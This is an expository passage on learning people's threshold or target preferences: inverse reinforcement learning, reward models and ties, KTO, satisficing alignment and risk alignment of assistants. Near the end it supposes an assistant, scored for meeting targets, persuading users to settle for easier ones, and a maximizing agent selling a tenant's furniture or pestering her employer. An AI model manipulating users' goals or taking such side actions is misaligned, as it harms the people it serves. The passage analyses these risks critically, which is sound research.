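### Distributions of reward and lists of risk measures

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution for the reward of each action instead of a single number. They look for rewards under which the expert's total is at least as likely as the imitator's to exceed any given level. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, means that everyone who prefers more to less would choose the expert's results. The training loss adds up violations of the condition across all levels.

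This condition treats every level as a possible target but does not identify which one the expert cares about. The researchers themselves also choose the imitator's attitude to risk. By default, the imitator maximizes the average of its worst 5% of outcomes, and this setting is fixed during training. The method is therefore much more useful for learning how variable someone's rewards are than for learning how the person feels about that variability.

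Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a person's attitude to risk. Their algorithm shows the person pairs of portfolios to choose between and keeps a probability for each risk measure on a list of candidates. It usually selects the next pair to distinguish between the two most probable candidates.

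Value-at-Risk, one family of candidate risk measures, sets a threshold on the probability rather than the outcome. At the 90% level, a person with this measure wants the best result they can count on nine times out of ten. Someone with a target fixes the result and wants the best chance of reaching it. Given a choice between a sure $90 and a coin flip for $120 or nothing, the first person takes the $90, while someone who needs $100 takes the coin flip.

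In tests with simulated investors, the algorithm could usually identify the right risk measure within about 100 questions, even when the investor chose the preferred portfolio only 60% of the time. When the investor's true measure was not on the list of candidates, the algorithm settled on a similar one, and the probability it assigned to that measure still approached 100%. This is reassuring if a near match is good enough, but it also shows that the probability only compares the candidates with each other. If the list includes no target-based measure, the algorithm could become almost certain about a measure that describes the person badly.

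### Comparing the methods

| Method | Can it represent a threshold? | Can the threshold move with context? | Does it report uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of total earnings | Only as a steep slope | No | Partly, by checking which utility functions fit |
| Matching the distribution of totals | No, though it can copy the resulting behaviour | No | No |
| Focused satisficing | It assumes one but does not estimate it | Yes, between demonstrations | Only about how often its behaviour is acceptable |
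| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Yes, as a limit on cost | Yes, if the data include the context | In some versions |
| Distributional inverse reinforcement learning | No | No | About rewards, not risk attitudes |
| Distortion riskmetrics | In probabilities, not outcomes | No | Yes, among the listed candidates |

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning comes closest to passing all three tests. However, it is usually applied to physical limits such as safe distances, which an observer can often see, and it assumes that people maximize a known reward within those limits. Lazzati and Metelli's enlarged state includes the running total, which a target model also needs. No method in the table estimates a hidden personal target that changes over time.

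### A sketch of a model with a hidden target

The following is only a sketch, and nobody has tested it as a system for learning from demonstrations. It gives a total of $x$ in week $k$ the value

$$u(x) + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[x \ge T_k],$$

which is Diecidue and van de Ven's model with a hidden target $T_k$ that can move. Here $u$ is ordinary utility and $b$ is the bonus for reaching the target. If $b$ is zero, the person has no target, so the learner can find that ordinary utility is enough. If $u$ is flat, the person has no use for money beyond the target.

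The learner would also need a rule for how $T_k$ changes from week to week and a model of people's mistakes. It could then keep a probability for each possible target and revise it after every choice. Suppose the learner knows that the woman whose need rose from 100 to 150 dollars cares only about meeting her need, and it starts with equal probabilities for 50, 100 and 150 dollars. Suppose also that when one option is more likely to meet her need, she picks it 90% of the time, and when both are equally likely to meet it, she picks each half the time. Her two choices in the first week then raise the probability that her need is 100 dollars to 89%.

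Her choice in the second week contradicts that estimate. If the learner assumes that her need never changes, it still assigns a 62% probability to 100 dollars. If it allows a 30% chance that she has a new need, drawn at random from the same three, it assigns 59% to 150 dollars and 34% to 100 dollars. An assistant with these probabilities would have good reason to ask her before acting.

In this example, we supplied the 90% and the 30%. A real learner would have to estimate them, and a surprising choice can mean either a mistake or a new target. Several choices within one week would help the learner tell which, since a mistake is unlikely to recur and a new target affects every choice.

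Such a model might still predict poorly, as Farber's model of taxi drivers with hidden daily targets did. A learner would probably do better with information about why the target changes, such as a calendar of bills or the person's statement of what they need this week.

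## Ratings and comparisons used to train language models

The methods in the previous section learn from what people do. Developers of language models rely more on raters' comparisons of finished answers, and they usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons. If a rater has a threshold, the comparisons contain some information about it, but much of that information can be lost before the language model is trained.

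### A rater who wants a good-enough answer

Suppose four answers to a question have qualities of 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of ten. A rater accepts any answer of 6 or above and does not care about quality beyond that. The rater has to pick a winner from every pair. When only one answer in a pair is acceptable, the rater picks the other by mistake once in 50 times.

| Pair | Chance that the rater picks the better answer |
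|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 50% |
| 5 and 7 | 98% |
| 7 and 9 | 50% |

A Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly. It gives 3 and 5 the same score and 7 and 9 the same higher score, with a gap of $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, about 3.9, between the two levels. The reward is therefore a step, like the rater's preferences. The gap depends on how reliable the rater is and does not measure how much a bad answer matters. With one slip in ten, the gap would be 2.2, and with no slips it would have no finite value.

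The fit does not always show where the threshold is, though. If the answers the rater sees are all acceptable or all unacceptable, the rater picks at random in every comparison. Because the model uses only differences between scores, its fit can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

Near-random choices also cause trouble if they are slightly biased. Suppose a rater who hardly cares which of two acceptable answers is better picks the longer one 55% of the time, which produces a score gap of 0.2. Developers usually train a language model to maximize the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. A model that originally gave the two answers equally often would then give the longer one 88% of the time.

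### What happens to ties

Raters who can declare a tie don't have to choose at random between responses they consider equally good, but many developers discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset in which 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons remained after ties were removed.

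Chen, Yang and colleagues studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Adding near-ties to the training data made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarization. The near-ties did no such harm when the researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with either of two existing formulas that assign ties their own probability. In the first, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items is too small to notice. However, the researchers selected the ties by automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show what ties judged by people would add.

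Rao and Kupper's threshold applies to the difference between two answers, whereas the rater above applies a threshold to each answer separately. That rater calls 7 and 9 a tie but not 5 and 7, although both pairs differ by 2. A tie-aware model can still represent this if it can give all answers above 6 the same score.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and found that the median share of ties among closely matched pairs of models was 21.1%. Requiring people to pick one answer hides these ties. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a forced choice records a clear preference and an undecided one in the same way.

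Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's ratings of two responses differed by an average of only 0.19 on a ten-point scale. When it had to compare them, it still picked a winner, but it often picked a different one when asked again. Equal ratings do not prove that two responses are equally good, however. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's ratings tied on 59.8% of pairs, while its direct comparisons tied on 3.9% and were much better at identifying the better response. A tie may therefore mean that both responses pass a threshold, that both fail it, or that the scale is too coarse to separate them.

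Asking for a rating as well as a comparison would help to separate these cases. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) combines the two for experts' judgements of paintings. Its model allows for ties and pulls the scores towards the experts' ratings on a five-point scale, so the scores have a fixed level as well as an order. For language models, a rater could say whether each answer is good enough.

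### When raters differ

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons from many people, without including in the model's input who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the input hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a score from voting theory that equals the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives, counting a tie as half a win.

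This can differ from ranking by average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

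They do not analyse raters with different acceptance thresholds, so the following example is an inference from their theorem. Suppose 20% of raters accept answers of quality 4 or higher, 50% require at least 6, and 30% require at least 8. Each rater always prefers an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one and otherwise picks either answer with equal probability.

| Quality | Raters who find it good enough | Borda count |
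|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 9 | 100% | 0.76 |

Satisfying another 10% of raters adds 0.05 to an answer's Borda count, because passing a rater's threshold raises the answer's chance of winning that rater's vote by 0.5, however many of the other answers pass. The fitted reward therefore ranks answers by the share of raters they satisfy. If every rater values an acceptable answer equally, this is also the ranking by average utility.

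The harm comes when users' stakes differ and no answer satisfies everyone. Suppose 70% of users need a plain explanation and 30% need a technical one. Comparisons favour the plain answer. But if a useless answer is five times as bad for the second group, the technical answer is better on average, with a value of 1.5 (0.3 × 5) against 0.7 (0.7 × 1) for the plain one.

Even when the reward ranks responses correctly, it no longer shows any individual rater's threshold. If raters have many different thresholds, the reward would rise smoothly with quality, like the utility function of a person with an uncertain target. A model that maximizes this reward will favor an answer of quality 9 even when the user would have been happy with a shorter one of quality 7. Discarding ties also removes information about how many raters needed the improvement. Every rater who distinguishes 7 from 9 prefers 9,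 so the remaining votes are unanimous whether 30% of raters needed it or 3%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of the range learned by one version of their method cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. When the same version didn't use the bottom 1%, it preferred the harmful response for 32.1% of the prompts, more than the standard model did.

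If raters have different thresholds, the range would be wide for an answer that satisfies about half of them. It would show that people disagree, but not which users need more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that single comparisons can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For instance, if a rater ties 7 with 9 and ranks both above 5, that rater's threshold is between 5 and 7. Another approach is to learn about each user separately. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to infer a personal reward function from a few of a user's labels. If those labels included ties or statements that an answer was good enough, such a method might learn a personal threshold.

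### Standards that rise

Thresholds also seem to change over time. Chatbot Arena lets voters mark both answers as bad, which directly records that neither met the voter's standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of language models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

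In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. A reward model trained only on those votes would not have reflected that people were rejecting more of the same models' answers.

The rise remained when the researchers controlled for the language and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions alone don't seem to explain it. It also appeared within individual voters, whom they identified by network address. They can't tell whether a voter's threshold rose or the voter became better at spotting flaws, and they count both as becoming pickier. In either case, a label of "good enough" from 2023 means something different from the same label in 2024. Comparing each model with other unchanged models in the same month reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

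### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

An earlier attempt to bring reference points into training used labels for single answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Training increases the value of responses labelled good, which is

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(r - z_0)}},$$

where $r$ measures how much more likely the model has become to give that response than it was before training, and $c$ sets the steepness. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the model's own responses. For responses labelled bad, the sign is reversed.

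The curve is S-shaped, like the value curve of prospect theory, but it has no jump or kink. By default it has no loss aversion, since good and bad labels carry equal weight. Its reference point depends on how far the model has moved from where it started, so it has little to do with what a user finds acceptable. Any threshold comes from the labels. If the data are ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest choosing a cut-off and calling everything above it good. Most of their experiments used pairs, and they labelled each winner good and each loser bad, which they call a naive assumption. If a rater finds both answers equally acceptable, this method labels one of them bad at random.

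The method still matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, it raised the score on a school mathematics test from 40.0% to 53.5%. Removing the reference point lowered that score by 4 points, and making the value curve concave everywhere lowered it by 11.

These results are weak evidence that people judge text against a reference point. The S-shape also makes training ignore examples that are very easy or very hard to fit, which helps when labels are wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preference data are clean and consistent, and say that a value function for money gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. Researchers have continued to use their method, for example to improve factual accuracy in *MR-Align* (2025).

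### Thresholds that designers set

In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade and colleagues (2025) argue for satisficing alignment, in which a chatbot maximizes one quality, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above an acceptable threshold. Their method, SITAlign, changes how a language model picks each word or part of a word, without retraining it. For each of the ten most likely candidates, SITAlign estimates how the finished response would score on each quality. It gives the secondary qualities just enough weight to meet their thresholds.

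To show that a threshold could be enough, the researchers used a reward model that scores harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers then tested three combinations.

| Quality to maximize | Quality to keep above a threshold |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Helpfulness | Humour |
| Quality of a summary | Faithfulness to the original text |

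In each case the threshold was set so that GPT-4 would rate the response at least as good as the baseline model's on the secondary quality half the time. On the first combination, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, a rival method that maximizes a weighted sum of the two qualities. On the second it was about 10% higher. MOD did better on the secondary qualities, as we would expect from a method that keeps optimizing them past the threshold.

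The designers choose the thresholds in advance. Chehade and colleagues suggest using GPT-4's judgements to find a reasonable level and human feedback to refine it. They note that acceptable levels vary between users, but the method does not learn each user's level. The constraint also applies to the average score rather than to the probability that a response is good enough. Two equally likely responses that score −4 and −20 meet the threshold because they average −12, even though the second falls well below it.

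### Do language models match people's attitudes to risk?

Comparing finished answers reveals little about people's attitudes to risk. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, warned that preference data may contain no information about these attitudes because of how the questions are structured. For example, a person who prefers 100 dollars to 50 might be risk-averse, risk-seeking or trying to reach a target, such as enough money for rent.

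*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could act on a described person's attitude to risk. In an earlier version of the study, by Liu, Yang and Tam, one language model wrote descriptions of 400 imaginary people. Two small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, then classified these people's attitudes to risk and acted for them, investing 10 dollars and choosing between gambles and sure sums.

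On the first two tasks, the models followed familiar patterns. Llama classified 44% of the men as risk-loving but only 4% of the women, and invested an average of $6.33 in shares for men and $5.11 for women. These differences almost disappeared in the gambles. The researchers fitted prospect theory to the choices and found that Llama weighted losses about half as heavily as gains for both sexes, the opposite of loss aversion.

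The researchers then used DPO to train the models to prefer statements that matched each person's attitude, such as a liking for safe investments. They tested the trained models on new descriptions of four kinds of people.

| Described attitude | Llama's weight on losses before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk for gains and losses | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Seeks risk for gains, avoids it for losses | 0.53 | 0.74 |
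| Avoids risk for gains, seeks it for losses | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Avoids risk for gains and losses | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Before training, Llama's answers showed less loss aversion for the most cautious people than for the most adventurous. Training corrected the order, but the most cautious people still weighed losses only about half as heavily as gains, and the curvature for gains hardly changed. The training labels came from the models' own classifications, with no check against real people's choices, so the procedure could teach a model to apply its stereotypes about men and women more consistently.

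*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) instead trained models towards particular utility functions. According to the project's web page, further training on choices shifted the models' risk preferences, but putting examples in the prompt did not. The functions came from two standard families of smooth utility curves and from prospect theory, so none had a jump at a target. Researchers could test for such a jump by describing a person who needs a certain amount, then raising that amount while keeping the options the same, as with the woman whose need rose from 100 to 150 dollars.

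## Which targets an assistant should serve

Once an assistant has correctly worked out that a person is trying to reach a target, what it should do next depends on why the person has that target. Two people can have the same target for very different reasons.

### Four kinds of target

Some targets reflect a real threshold. A tenant whose landlord will evict her for paying 10 dollars too little needs the option most likely to cover the rent, even if another option pays more on average. An assistant can also try to make the threshold less strict, for example by asking the landlord to accept the last 10 dollars a week late. If the landlord agrees, the tenant no longer needs to gamble to avoid a small shortfall.

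Other targets are goals that a person endorses even though nobody else would reward them for succeeding. A runner may simply want to finish a marathon in under four hours, as do many of the runners whose times bunch at round numbers. Suppose a steady pace gives her a certain time of 4:01, while a faster start gives her an even chance of 3:58 or 4:20. The steady pace is eight minutes better on average, but it rules out finishing in under four hours. A helpful assistant tells her what a bad day would be like and, if she still wants to try, helps her plan the faster start.

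A target can also be a rule of thumb that saves effort. A traveller may book the first decent hotel under 100 dollars because comparing hotels is tedious. An assistant can compare hundreds in seconds, so it has no reason to stop at the first one.

Finally, a target can be mistaken. Suppose a student thinks the pass mark is 60 when it is 50. Revising the whole syllabus would give her 55 for certain, while revising half the topics would give her an even chance of 70 or 40. She chooses the second plan because only it can get her to 60. That plan gives her a 50% chance of passing, while the first would guarantee a pass, so an assistant should tell her the real pass mark rather than just help her with the plan she chose.

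These cases are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. An assistant can distinguish the tenant from the traveller by asking what happens if they fall just short of their target. Checking the course handbook would reveal the student's mistake.

The reason for the target also affects when an assistant should mention an option that exceeds it. Suppose the tenant needs 100 dollars for rent and has found a sure 100. If a sure 130 is available for the same work, the assistant should say so, since she loses nothing and may have a use for the extra money. A 90% chance of 300 dollars pays 270 on average, but one time in ten she would lose her home, so the assistant should not take it for her. The gamble is worth mentioning if she could borrow the rent from a friend when it fails. If she had instead chosen 100 dollars only to avoid searching further, she would probably want to hear about the gamble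 straight away.

### Are targets errors to correct?

On one view, choices that depart from expected utility theory are errors, and a good assistant corrects them. Not all target-based choices are errors by this standard. For example, a tenant who always maximizes her chance of reaching a known sum obeys the theory, and her utility function is a single step at that sum.

The conflict arises mainly when a target moves with the options on offer. Suppose a shopper prefers a 300-dollar camera to a better one at 500 dollars. A salesperson then shows her a 1,500-dollar camera. She doesn't want it, but it raises her idea of acceptable quality, and she buys the 500-dollar one. This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option that a person doesn't choose should not change what they choose. The Allais paradox, which LiCalzi explained with a moving target, breaks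 a different rule called independence, under which mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which of the two a person prefers.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people themselves regard such choices as mistakes. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first decided, for each of six rules of this kind, whether to let the researchers apply the rule on their behalf or to make the choice themselves. This decision could affect their pay. They accepted the rules about 85% of the time, and deliberately absurd opposites of the same rules only about 10% of the time.

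The participants then chose between lotteries that had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, about as often as those who had not (24%). Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
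|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

Most people seem to think they made a mistake when irrelevant alternatives affected their choices. The evidence is much weaker for violations of independence. In an online version with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, but they also changed them to fit its absurd opposite in 31%. Some may have gone along with whatever rule was on the screen.

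In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. Participants were clearly more willing to change their choices to follow the real rule than to follow its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity (if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C). An experiment with 451 new participants confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with a smaller effect. If these results carry over from lotteries to shopping, an assistant has good reason to tell the shopper that the third camera changed her choice. It has less reason to tell someone who shows the Allais pattern that they are wrong.

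The main objection to treating departures from the rules as errors is that many people break the rules on purpose. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original design made the rules look too attractive. They removed the absurd opposites and let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also displayed the lotteries to show why someone might break a rule. For example, one lottery could pay nothing on the same draw for which the other paid 30 euros, and a person might accept slightly worse odds to avoid regretting that outcome. Among the 237 participants' violations that had a clear interpretation, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and rejected the rule, and about 30% were mistakes.

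Defenders of the first view can reply that people become more consistent when they have time to reflect. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them pairs of choices that ought to match. Among the 237 students who attended two sessions, the share of pairs that conflicted fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The students changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already matched, so they were not simply giving new answers whenever asked. On average, they did not become clearly more or less cautious.

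However, reflection did not reduce violations of one rule, which concerns reference points based on what might have happened instead. These violations are the most like having a target, because someone who wants to do at least as well as they could have done is using such a reference point as a target.

An assistant can show people where their choices conflict with a rule they accept, explain what they might gain or lose, and let them decide, so it does not have to judge in advance which departures are mistakes. But it should not do this too often. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time, which may be a sign of fatigue.

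### Should an assistant match a person's attitude to risk?

A second view is that a person's attitude to risk is their own business, and an assistant should adopt it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for Rethink Priorities, distinguishes proxies, which act as the user would, from off-the-shelf tools, which let the user choose from a menu of risk attitudes set by the developers. The case for matching the user's attitude is strongest for proxies, such as an assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in the user's name.

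Which targets an assistant should serve also depends on whether people value caution for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client cares only about money, she has lost nothing. If she also minds having her savings put at risk, the adviser has wronged her even though the bet paid off.

Retirement saving also provides the best objection to matching. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an investment firm's figures for what 10,000 dollars in 1970 would have become by 2014.

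| Portfolio | Final value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | $892,028 | 44.4% |

Suppose a saver hated losses but needed $500,000 to retire. An assistant that matched her dislike of losses would have chosen the conservative portfolio, and she would have missed her target by more than $110,000.

A defender of matching can reply that both attitudes are the user's, so she should decide which matters more. The assistant can show her the table and warn her that future returns may differ, but overruling her without asking would be paternalistic. Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe a compromise in which an assistant matches the user within limits. For example, a self-driving car should not copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

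Matching people's willingness to take risks is also harder when they have targets, because that willingness changes with their needs, as it did for the woman whose need rose from 100 to 150 dollars. An assistant would do better to adopt her goal and work out each week how much risk it requires.

### Should preferences guide an assistant at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should not be aligned with preferences, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and those preferences change over time and conflict between situations. They accept that a learned reward function can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. But they argue that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, and that the people affected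 by those standards should negotiate them.

The two approaches can lead to different actions. Suppose the tenant's best chance of making the rent is to lie on a loan application, and she would prefer to do so. An assistant that served only her preferences would help her lie, but a good human assistant would refuse and look for another way to raise the money. An assistant that followed the good human assistant's standards would also tell the student about the pass mark, even though she never asked anyone to check it.

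One objection is that such standards are vague, and that whoever writes them can impose their own idea of what users ought to want. For example, a bank might decide that a good assistant encourages people to save more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake should have a say, and that different systems can follow different standards. This only partly answers the objection, since people may not agree and a large company may have more influence than its users.

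An assistant also can't learn from standards how much the rent is, or whether this runner cares about four hours. It still has to learn people's targets, so the role-based view is better as a guide to using those targets than as a substitute for learning them.

### Targets that adapt to what is on offer

People often lower their targets when good options are scarce, as Simon expected and as the students in Berninghaus and colleagues' experiment did. Philosophers call preferences that adjust this way adaptive. Such preferences are a problem for any assistant that takes a person's current target as given.

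Suppose a woman in a town with few good jobs has come to see 12 dollars an hour as satisfactory, and her target moves halfway towards the pay of each new job. If her assistant stops at the first job paying 12 dollars, her target stays at 12. If it keeps looking and finds her a job at 16 dollars, her target rises to 14, and a second job at that rate raises it to 15. An assistant that always stops at 12 dollars meets her target every time, but she may never learn that she could have earned more.

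Raising her target can also harm her. If she takes the job at 16 dollars, loses it, and can find only jobs at 12, she will be 2 dollars short of a target she would not otherwise have had. An assistant that keeps encouraging people to want more could make them less content without making them better off.

An assistant may also have an incentive to lower the user's target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for carrying out instructions might persuade people to give it easier ones. Suppose an assistant scores 1 point each week that it meets the user's target, and it has a 95% chance of reaching 100 dollars or a 60% chance of reaching 150 dollars. Its expected score is 0.95 points a week if it persuades the user to settle for 100 dollars, but 0.60 if it helps with the 150-dollar target.

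As a remedy, they suggest an assistant with no preference between outcomes that follow from different instructions. It would work as hard as it could towards whichever target the user set, but would have no reason to influence which target the user chose. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

Even an assistant without such incentives can't avoid influencing people, because saying nothing helps keep a low target in place. The most defensible course is to tell the job seeker what other jobs pay, how likely she is to get one and what she would have to give up to try, and then let her set her own target. If she still wants the job at 12 dollars because it is close to her children's school, the assistant has no reason to press her.

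### Agents that aim at a level themselves

An assistant can serve a person's target and still be a maximizer. If it maximizes the tenant's chance of making the rent, it has reason to sell her furniture or pester her employer just to raise that chance from 99% to 99.9%, unless its designers have also told it to take these side effects into account. Some researchers therefore want to build agents that aim for an acceptable range instead of a maximum.

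Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues describe an agent of this kind in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). The user gives the agent a range for the average total it should achieve, and the agent adjusts this range at every step.

Suppose the user wants a trading agent to make an average profit of between 90 and 110 dollars. The agent works out that its average profit could be anywhere from 60 to 80 dollars after action A, depending on what it does later, and anywhere from 120 to 160 after action B. Neither range overlaps the user's, so the agent shifts the user's range down by 30 dollars for A, to 60–80, and up by 30 for B, to 120–140. It then chooses between A and B with equal probability, so its overall average profit is still between 90 and 110.

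Suppose the agent takes action B, and the market is then equally likely to be good or bad. The agent could still average between 160 and 200 dollars in a good market and between 80 and 120 in a bad one. It aims for 160–180 if the market is good and 80–100 if it is bad, because these two ranges average to 120–140. Whenever a range is too wide for what is still possible, the agent shrinks it. It repeats these steps until the task is finished.

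Dima and colleagues prove that their method keeps the average within the user's range if that range is achievable. The proof covers environments with a finite number of situations, where the agent knows the odds and no situation can occur twice. The method can also handle several quantities at once, such as how many apples and oranges to buy and how much to spend.

When the odds are unknown, an agent could learn the lowest and highest achievable totals by trial and error. It could use methods related to Q-learning, a standard way to estimate the total reward each action leads to. Preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest this works.

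Many actions can keep the average within the range, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest that it could prefer actions similar to those people usually take, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause chaos. The proof does not show that such an agent would do less harm than a maximizer.

A guarantee about the average is also not enough for someone with a real threshold, because the agent could still often fall short of it. For the tenant, the agent should control a quantity that is 1 if she can pay the rent and 0 if she can't, so that its average is her chance of paying. She could then ask for a chance of at least 95%. Adding an upper limit of 98% would discourage the agent from going to extremes, but it might leave her with a risk of eviction that the agent could easily have removed.

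Whether to build agents like this is a separate question from whether people have targets. A maximizing agent can help someone reach a target, and an agent that aims for a range can work for someone who would always like more money. Similarly, the thresholds that designers set for language models need not match any threshold in the user's mind. Evidence that people satisfice is therefore not a reason to build AI systems that do. Even if everyone maximized expected utility, designers would still have reason to worry about what a powerful maximizer might do with a badly specified goal.
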